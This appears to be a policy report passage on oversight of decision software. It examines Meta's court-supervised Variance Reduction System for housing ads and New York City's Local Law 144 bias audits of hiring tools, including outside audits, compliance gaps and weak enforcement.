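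Unlike the replay, a live monitor would have to wait up to two years for each result, because COMPAS predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years. Courts would go on using the scores in the meantime. FairMon compares its running estimate directly with the threshold, and its published rules don't include a confidence interval. It can hold early estimates near a starting value so that the first few cases don't set off an alarm, but with a few hundred people in each group, a gap of 11 points may still be due to chance.

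The second test used live public data. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms must submit a statement of reasons to a public database for each decision to remove or restrict content. Baumeister and colleagues compared the share of decisions made by software alone on the Google Play Store in December 2025, by language. For Italian and English content, the share stayed above 90 per cent all month. For German, it fluctuated, often falling below 80 per cent and approaching 100 per cent at weekends, presumably because the German-speaking moderators were off work.

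The researchers suggest that language and the day of the week may affect the quality of moderation. The figures show that the store handled languages differently, but the test did not measure whether the decisions were right, so it is unclear who was better off. The test also relied on records supplied by Google. Even so, the researchers did not need Google's permission or access to its software, and a regulator or a newspaper could run the same check.

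## Meta's housing ads and the limit on demographic variance

The fairness shields described above changed decisions in stored data. In January 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, turned on a similar controller for real housing ads in the United States. A lawsuit had alleged that Meta's software discriminated when choosing who saw these ads, and the settlement expressed the duty not to discriminate as a percentage limit. Software enforced the limit by changing what Meta bid for each viewer, and a consulting firm checked the results every four months.

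### Three allegations

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing and housing advertisements based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status (chiefly having children) or national origin. The federal housing department, HUD, opened a case against Facebook (now Meta) in August 2018 and charged it with discrimination in March 2019. The company chose to have a federal court decide the case, and the two sides then negotiated for three years. The government filed its lawsuit and the settlement on 21 June 2022.

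The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) describes three practices. The first was targeting by trait, which until 2019 let housing advertisers choose which kinds of people to exclude. HUD's investigators tried the tool and excluded women from a housing ad's audience by setting a switch to "men".

The second practice was a tool called Lookalike Audience. An advertiser supplied a list of people, such as its hundred best customers, and the software found other users who resembled them. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, the company agreed to stop using sex, age, postcode and some other facts in the version for housing, job and credit ads. Testers then gave both versions an all-male list. The original version delivered the ad to an audience that was 99 per cent male, and the new one to an audience that was more than 95 per cent male. Removing sex made little difference,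 evidently because the rest of the data on each user contained enough clues to it.

The third allegation concerned Meta's own choices about who sees an ad. If a landlord asks Meta to show an ad to any adult in Cleveland, but the budget covers only a fraction of them, Meta's software picks the people it predicts will click. If white users have clicked more often on similar ads, the software may show this one mostly to white users, even though the landlord never asked for that. The government called this intentional discrimination because Meta had designed software that used such patterns. It also alleged disparate impact, meaning that a practice burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification, regardless of intent.

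Meta denied all the allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022), which Meta's lawyers also signed, records that the company disputed whether the Act applied to its conduct. No court ruled on that question. The two sides agreed on a way to measure Meta's ads without resolving whether Meta had wronged anyone.

### The terms

Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054 under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). This was the legal maximum, and roughly what the company earned from advertising every 32 seconds in 2021. The agreement provides no payment to users who were not shown housing ads, few of whom could have come forward because people seldom learn of ads they did not see.

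The most burdensome terms required Meta to change its product. Meta had to stop offering the lookalike tool for housing ads and give the government 30 days to object to any new targeting option. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System, which would bring the audience that saw a housing ad closer to the audience the advertiser had asked for. The agreement did not set targets for how much closer. If the parties could not agree on targets by the end of 2022, the agreement would lapse and the lawsuit could resume.

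The parties needed nine extra days to agree on the targets, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) gave in a letter to the judge on 9 January. The letter also extended the agreement to 27 June 2026.

### From discrimination to a percentage

The targets rest on two ratios. An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. For a group g, such as women:

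eligible ratio = impressions of all ads shown to members of g in the eligible audience ÷ impressions of all ads shown to the whole eligible audience

delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to members of g ÷ all impressions of this ad

The first ratio covers the past 30 days and the second covers the life of the ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences between them:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

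Variance here means the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for an ad's delivery ratios to match its eligible ratios, which differs from variance in statistics. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an ad whose eligible ratios are 0.5 for men and 0.5 for women, while its delivery ratios are 0.4 and 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 per cent, and moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would bring it to zero. Meta calculates variance separately for race, using four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

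The formula is a form of demographic parity in which the benefit is an impression. It measures balance against Meta's existing ad traffic, which has odd effects. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women fit the landlord's criteria, but the men spend more time on Facebook and each see 200 ads a month, while the women each see 100. The eligible ratio for men is then two-thirds, and showing the ad to men twice as often as to women counts as perfect balance. Meta can defend this, since people who spend more time online give it more chances to show them any ad. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn that draws on Imana and colleagues' work, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that a non-discrimination goal should not depend on how a platform delivered ads in the past.

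The limit also allows large disparities for small groups. If Black users account for 12 per cent of eligible impressions but 2 per cent of the ad's actual impressions, while the white share rises from 60 to 70 per cent, the variance is exactly 10 per cent. The ad passes, although Black users received only a sixth of the impressions they would have received in proportion to their eligible share.

Coverage is the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit during a four-month reporting period. The required coverage rose in three steps during 2023. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, for example, the share with a variance for sex of at most 10 per cent had to reach 82.6 per cent by April, 87.2 by August and 91.7 by December. The table shows the final targets and later results from the March and October 2024 editions of *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* by Guidehouse, the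 consulting firm that reviewed Meta's figures.

| Impressions per ad | Variance | Required coverage from December 2023 | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 | Race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| More than 1,000 | Race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |
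| At least 300 | Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 | Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 | Race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 | Race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in both periods. But the targets allow almost one in five housing ads to exceed the 10 per cent limit on racial variance, and they set no maximum variance for those ads.

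### How the system changes a bid

Whenever Meta has room to show a user an ad, its software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Each ad gets a score, and the highest score wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the estimated chance that this user will click, or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta's software bids for them. The Variance Reduction System applies a multiplier to the bid. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10, an action rate of 0.02 for a particular man and a quality score of 0.05. Its total is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it loses to a shoe ad with a total of 0.28. If men have seen too little of the housing ad, the system might multiply the bid by 1.2, which raises the total to 0.29, and the man sees the housing ad.

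The controller works in a loop. Once an ad is running, Meta counts its impressions by group, adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, and calculates the variance. A machine-learning module, trained on past data, then chooses whether to raise or lower the bid for each possible viewer. Imana and colleagues explain that the module receives the latest variance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. The embedding must contain some information about sex and race, or the module could not steer impressions towards one group. This correction presumably relies on the same hidden clues that made the 2019 reform of the lookalike tool fail.

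When a shield reverses a loan approval, an identifiable person loses the loan. Meta's system only shifts the odds in thousands of small auctions, so there is no refused applicant to whom Meta owes an explanation. Advertisers get little explanation either, because Meta does not show them the multiplier or its effect on what they pay.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't ask for race, so it estimates it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and postcode area to calculate a probability for each racial group. Meta assigns the user to the most probable group, with 50 per cent as the cut-off, so someone whose probabilities are 55 per cent white and 45 per cent Black counts as white. Guidehouse found in its tests that variance and coverage were both sensitive to this cut-off, but it accepted 50 per cent as standard practice. Imana and colleagues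 warn that errors in such estimates can hide disparities.

### What Guidehouse could verify

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent, and paid its fees. The settlement barred any firm that had already worked for either side on the matter. It also let the reviewer request any information it needed to verify compliance, with the judge as the final arbiter.

Guidehouse worked from totals. For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta supplied the total number of ad impressions each group in the eligible audience had received, the number that came from that ad, and its own variance figure. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and the coverage, and its results differed from Meta's by 0.0 percentage points on all eight measures in both periods shown above. This shows that Meta did the calculations correctly, but the check would not have detected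 errors in Meta's impression counts. Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

Guidehouse also tested the methods behind Meta's totals. It had no records of individual users, so it created a synthetic data set representing ten days of housing ads and used it to test how Meta sampled users, estimated race and added noise. Meta estimates each eligible ratio from a sample of about 6,000 users, and for at least part of 2023 many samples were too small. Between 24 November and 31 December, about 10 per cent of them contained less than three-quarters of the users requested. Meta's sampling software is designed to raise an alert when more than 1 per cent of a day's requests fall that short, but Guidehouse reported that Meta found the fault while investigating the results of the synthetic-data tests.

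Guidehouse estimated how far the small samples could have inflated the coverage and concluded that Meta would have met the targets regardless. The margin was thin. For ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage for race at the 10 per cent limit was 81.3 per cent against a target of 80.1. In its October report, Guidehouse found that the margin had grown to 3.7 points and that the sampling software was performing as expected. According to a footnote in Guidehouse's June 2024 report, the figures exclude some housing ads that advertisers had also placed in another special category, such as employment.

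If Meta had missed a target, it would have had to explain the likely cause and its plan to fix it. After two misses in a row, the government could have started a formal dispute, but the two sides would have had to talk for at least 60 days before going to the judge. Meta could have been out of compliance for about ten months before a court heard of it. Even so, this was accountability in Bovens's narrow sense, though the forum was the Justice Department and the court, and the people who might not have been shown the ads had no part in it.

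### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues, computer scientists at Princeton and the University of Southern California, tested the system without Meta's help. They ran each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad and once without the label. Meta applies the system to ads that advertisers label this way, so adding the label turned the system on. Real housing ads must carry the label, so the researchers instead used ads for golf, two universities, insurance, a financial product and a hair product associated with Black women. They tested the six ads for two attributes, race and gender, on three separate audiences, which made 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

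Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, so the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race. For the race tests, they uploaded lists containing only Black voters from some media markets and only white voters from others. They could then tell viewers' race from where Meta reported that an ad had appeared.

The variance for race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs without the system. With the system, it was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15 of them. The variance for gender was below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 ads without the system, so there was less to correct.

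Alongside this improvement, the system reduced the number of different people an ad reached by 9.82 per cent and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12.02 per cent, averaged over all 36 pairs. Meta's revenue per ad stayed the same because the advertiser still spent the $20, so the losses fell on advertisers and viewers.

Meta had volunteered to use the system for job and credit ads too, and the researchers tried those labels on the hair-product ad. Black users made up an estimated 42 per cent of the eligible audience. They received 60 to 65 per cent of the impressions with no label, 55 to 60 per cent with a job or credit label, and 43 to 44 per cent with the housing label. The voluntary version left the variance above 10 per cent, and Meta has not published targets for it. The test used a single ad with three audiences, so it shows that the voluntary version was weaker in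 this case but not how much weaker it usually is.

The main experiment also has weaknesses. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that had the system on. This is partly circular, because ads tend to lie close to their own average. They checked the estimate against the number of people on their lists whom Meta had matched to real accounts. By that method the audience was 43 per cent Black and 45 per cent male, compared with estimates of 42 and 45. Ads for golf and hair products also ended up with much the same racial mix once both carried the housing label, which is hard to explain without the system.

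The two ads in each pair went to different people so that they would not bid against each other, but this means they may have faced different competition. The audiences contained only Black and white voters from one state, in equal numbers. Ordinary housing ads are evidently harder to balance, since 14.5 per cent of the larger ones still exceeded the limit for race in mid-2024. The extra cost may also differ for an advertiser who spends thousands of dollars over several weeks. The finding that the system shifts delivery by race is much firmer than the 12 per cent estimate of the extra cost.

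### Three gaps in the terms

Imana and colleagues also read the settlement for ways in which Meta could comply with it and still leave people no better off.

The formula counts impressions and ignores how many people see the ad. For example, suppose 100 men see a housing ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is zero, although 100 men know about the flat and only one woman does. Meta already reports how many different people an ad reaches, so the formula could have counted people instead.

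Coverage counts every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million, so Meta could apply the system to small ads and exempt the biggest. Meta does not publish impression counts for housing ads, so the researchers used a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The targets allow 19 per cent of ads to exceed the 10 per cent limit for race. If those were the largest ads in the sample, they would account for 78.9 per cent of all impressions, compared with about 19 per cent if they were chosen at random.

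Housing ads may vary less in size than political ones, and the researchers offer no evidence that Meta spared its big customers. Guidehouse could have checked this, because the data it received included the impressions and variance for each ad. Imana and colleagues recommend that the reviewer do so and that future agreements set separate targets for large and small advertisers.

The third gap is levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. If an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, a system could equalise the numbers by showing it to 200 more women or to 200 fewer men. The settlement treats these outcomes alike. Imana and colleagues saw signs of levelling down with the hair-product ad. In four of its six comparisons, the system reduced the ad's reach in both groups, and in a fifth, one group's reach fell sharply without a matching gain for the other.

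How much this matters depends on what the ad offers. A landlord with one flat to let will end up with one tenant whether 1,000 people see the ad or 900, so the mix of viewers matters more than the total. The settlement's definition of housing ads also includes mortgages and home insurance, which a company can sell to everyone who qualifies. Each person who misses one of these ads may therefore lose an opportunity, even if people of other races miss it equally often.

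Ebadolahi adds that the system covers only two of the Act's seven grounds, leaving out disability and national origin among others. It also treats sex and race separately. Suppose the eligible audience is split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and Meta splits an ad's impressions equally between Black men and white women. Each sex and each race gets half the impressions, so both variances are zero even though no Black woman has seen the ad.

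### Splitting the budget

To test whether the higher cost was necessary for a balanced audience, Imana and colleagues ran a second set of 36 comparisons. In each, they spent $20 on one ad with the housing label and $5 on each of four copies of it, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of the comparisons, the four copies together reached more people in all the groups they examined, and each person cost less to reach.

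An advertiser can also understand this method immediately, unlike a hidden multiplier. The researchers present it as evidence that a better system than Meta's is possible, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. They also aren't designed to meet the settlement's benchmark, which for these audiences was closer to 42 to 58 than 50 to 50.

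Most landlords do not know the race of the people they advertise to, and the settlement forbids Meta to let them target by race. Meta would therefore have to split each landlord's budget using its own estimates of users' race. Sorting individual users by race to show them housing ads would be uncomfortably close to the first practice in the complaint, even though the purpose is the opposite. The existing module avoids using anyone's race directly, and a company's lawyers might well prefer it for that reason alone.

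### The case for the system

The government's case for settling is partly that a trial could have taken years and ended in defeat. Meta disputed that the Act applied to it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* also points out that no court had previously supervised how Meta targets and delivers ads. The department had concluded that the new system would substantially reduce the variances, and officials hoped that other companies would follow.

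Meta described the aim more modestly. Cormican (2022), writing for Meta in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, said the system would make the audience for a housing ad more closely reflect the people eligible to see it. Meta also went further than it had to. According to RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*, the company announced at the outset that it would extend the approach to job and credit ads and retire its lookalike tool for them as well.

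The outside experiments support the central claim. A black-box test found large racial skews without the system and small ones with it, which is better evidence than most companies can offer for a fairness measure. The experiments also show that Meta's system did not preserve an ad's reach or share the cost, a gap in the settlement, which required neither.

### After 27 June 2026

The court's order bound Meta, and the judge could enforce it, only for the term of the agreement. The order, the judge's power to enforce it, and the government's promise not to sue Meta over the same practices all ended on 27 June 2026 unless the parties extended them. The Fair Housing Act remains in force, but it sets no limit on variance, and no reviewer checks Meta's figures under it.

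Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced what happened next. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest covering the period to August 2024. Five more full reporting periods followed before the agreement was due to end. Guidehouse may well have reviewed them, since the settlement required the reviews but did not require anyone to publish them. As of November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed nothing in the court file after January 2023, and no dispute over Meta's compliance had reached the judge in that time.

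Meta has kept the labels. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a page for software developers updated in May 2026, still describes the special categories and says that Meta may reject ads without the right one. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published policies, recorded that a Meta help page still had advice on rejected housing ads in late August, two months after the oversight was due to end. The labels don't prove that the multiplier still works, but anyone who can buy ads can test it by repeating the 18 race comparisons. That would take 36 ads at $20 each, or $720.

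## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's law on hiring software requires much less than the checks on Meta, whose figures Guidehouse reviewed every four months against targets that a court could enforce. Once a year, an employer must have an outside auditor calculate a set of ratios. It must also post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. The law doesn't require any monitoring between audits, and the city mostly relies on complaints to enforce it.

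The New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) on 10 November 2021, and it became law a month later without the mayor's signature. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, held two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules and twice postponed enforcement, which began on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

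### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score or classify people, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement about whom to hire or promote. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers and applicants, explains that this includes screening as well as the final choice. The law covers a program that discards half the CVs before a recruiter reads any, but not one that searches a database for people who haven't applied. The job must be attached to an office in the city, though the employee may work there only part of the time or be fully remote.

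Most disputes about coverage are about the meaning of "substantially assist". Under the department's rules, a tool meets the test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If a firm gives a program's score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 30 and a written test 30, the law covers the program. If the firm changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35, and never lets the score overrule anyone, the law no longer covers it, even though the software and its scores are unchanged.

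The research institute Data & Society had argued in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that a draft of this definition was narrower than the Council had intended. Employers also decide for themselves whether the definition applies to them, and Wright and colleagues point out that the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

An employer covered by the law must have had the tool audited within the past year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have helped develop the tool, or have a financial interest in either company, but the city keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer must post the results with the number of applicants in each group and the source of the data. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice, naming the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess, though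 a general notice on its careers page is enough.

The employer bears these duties even if it rents the tool from a vendor who knows far more about it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that the law doesn't define whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so nobody can predict how much a breach will cost.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

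The auditor's main job is arithmetic. For a tool that decides who goes forward, it consists of two divisions:

selection rate = people in the group who were selected ÷ people in the group who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If 500 men and 400 women apply, and the tool advances 200 of the men and 120 of the women, the selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent. The men's impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

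American employers usually compare such a figure with 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have generally regarded a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.75 is a reason to investigate, but an employer could still be discriminating at 0.85.

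The city's law doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. According to the department's guide, employers don't have to act on a bad result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might well be breaking city, state or federal anti-discrimination laws.

The impact ratio is demographic parity written as a fraction, so it doesn't account for who would have done the job well. It can also understate differences in rejection rates when nearly everyone passes. If a tool advances 99 per cent of men and 97 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.98, yet the tool rejects women three times as often as men.

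Many tools only give each candidate a score. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. But employers rarely interview exactly the top half. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio of the two scoring rates is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, then 8 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women get an interview. The law does not require anyone to calculate the ratio of these interview rates, which is 0.25.

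The audits go further than Meta's settlement in one respect, because they must report results for combinations such as Black women as well as for each sex and race separately. They don't cover age or disability. The auditor may also omit any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because small samples are unreliable. Meta estimated race from surnames and postcodes, but the city forbids auditors to infer it. The audits give only the total number of applicants who don't state their race or sex.

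### What 155 students found

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, along with large internship providers. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked everything the students collected, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

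| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The researchers explain why nobody can conclude from this that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. They list seven reasons why either document might be missing. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may be keeping its audit private. It may send its notices by e-mail or post, or may have put the documents somewhere hard to find. Some of these are breaches and others are lawful, but an outsider can't tell which applies.

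Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate the rate of non-compliance without knowing how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the e-mails, 23 replied that the law didn't apply to them, which may have been true in every case.

The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. (Elsewhere the paper says 96 per cent were above 0.8, which would leave about 15.) The tools' results may really have been that even, but employers also had a reason to hide bad ones. One continuing violation can cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence in such a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an employer to pay for the audit but not publish it.

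There is some evidence that this happened. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors described clients who had done that, and some thought that many or even most tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer didn't reply when they asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool.

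The sample leans towards employers of graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. Neither limitation affects the main point about missing audits.

### What 116 audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) drew on a larger collection, which included every audit the team could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, and the others are at universities. The city keeps no public register, so six people spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Employers often erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address, so the team began saving permanent copies. They had to leave out one report because it disappeared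 before they had saved it properly.

The final collection contained 44 reports from 31 organisations. These reports included 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. The collection covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. This is consistent with the earlier count of nine in 386, because the 13 distinct reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each. With so many comparisons, some between small groups, one low ratio can occur by chance even if the tool is fair.

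Missing data make the ratios less certain still. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants are of unknown race, then the group's true selection rate lies within these limits:

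s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Both limits assume that all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to the group in question. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. In an audit with 100 Black applicants, for example, the tool might select 40, while white applicants have the highest selection rate, 45 per cent. The reported ratio would be 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or 0.89. If the race of 50 more applicants is unknown, the Black selection rate could be anything from 27 to 60 per cent, and the ratio anything from 0.59 to well above 1.

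By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. The second figure is more realistic, and still large enough to make a reported ratio of 0.85 hard to trust.

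Comparing audits was harder than reading a single one. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even for different kinds of job. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. A candidate who reads JetBlue's audit may therefore learn very little about the company's own hiring.

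About a sixth of the reports used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real applicants. The city sets no standard for such data. One auditor generated the candidates' scores with a random number function, so the results gave no information about the hiring tool.

Some auditors also disagreed with the rule that an impact ratio should divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio calculated this way can't exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained one above 1. The team found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones. Without version numbers for the tools, the team often couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool was different or because the applicants were.

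Companies still drew conclusions from these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no audit that this firm had marked as failed.

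### The Comptroller's audit

A law that relies on complaints works only if people know they have grounds to complain and their complaints reach the enforcing agency. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the department received two complaints about hiring tools in that period.

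The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint route by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that three of 12 calls got through. With so few calls, the true share of lost complaints could be anywhere from under half to nearly all. Even the lowest share in that range would be a serious fault in a system that depends on complaints, and it would make the total of two complaints useless as a measure of how employers behave.

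Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DCI also carried out all the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found duplicated results.

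In the second test, the Comptroller's staff repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. The department hasn't confirmed these findings, but the gap is too wide to be explained by borderline cases. The Comptroller's explanation was that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

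In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the Council in June 2025 that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. She described its approach as "education-first" and said it had not received many complaints.

According to Timko and Schmidt, the department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 violations the Comptroller had found.

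It isn't settled whether the department may act on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the department may enforce the law proactively but rarely does.

### Enforcement in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) gives a budget of about $78.5 million and an authorised staff of 561, the largest in the agency's history, although only 409 of the posts were filled. The settlements and legal actions it lists involved delivery apps, fast-food franchises, a car dealer and several employment agencies, but none concerned a hiring tool.

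By November, lawyers in the city were expecting more enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert to the law firm's clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, and a Council bill introduced in May would create an office with an online portal for complaints about AI. A working portal would address the fault that the test calls exposed, but it wouldn't help applicants who never learn that a tool assessed them.

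### A rejected candidate's options

Suppose a woman applies for an accounting job at a Manhattan firm, and a program scores her too low for an interview. Before applying, she could have found a notice on the firm's careers page, if she knew to look. She would have learned from it that a program assesses, say, "numerical reasoning" and "attention to detail". Wright and colleagues' students clicked through 17 pages on average looking for such a notice and often found none.

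A job applicant might prefer a human reviewer. DLA Piper describes a right to opt out by requesting an alternative process, but the department's guide only requires employers to explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, such as those on disability. If the applicant has no claim under those laws, the employer can refuse her request, and she must either accept the tool or not apply.

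After the rejection, the applicant can read the audit summary, which gives an impact ratio of 0.86 for women, perhaps calculated from several companies' applicants. The summary doesn't include her own score, what lowered it, or whether the program made a mistake, and the guide mentions no right to find out. She also can't compare the program with the firm's recruiters, because nobody has to publish an impact ratio for them.

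If a job applicant can't find an audit, she can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection by calling 311 or using its website. The department asks for the name and type of the tool, which the firm's notice to her doesn't have to contain. If her complaint succeeds, the firm pays a penalty for the missing audit, but her application stays rejected. The law does not itself let her sue the firm.

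If a candidate believes the tool discriminated against her, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection will refer her to the city's Commission on Human Rights. In Bovens's terms, the employer answers to one forum for its paperwork and to another for discrimination, and the second considers a case only if somebody brings it. An impact ratio from the audit could help her there, if the employer has published one.

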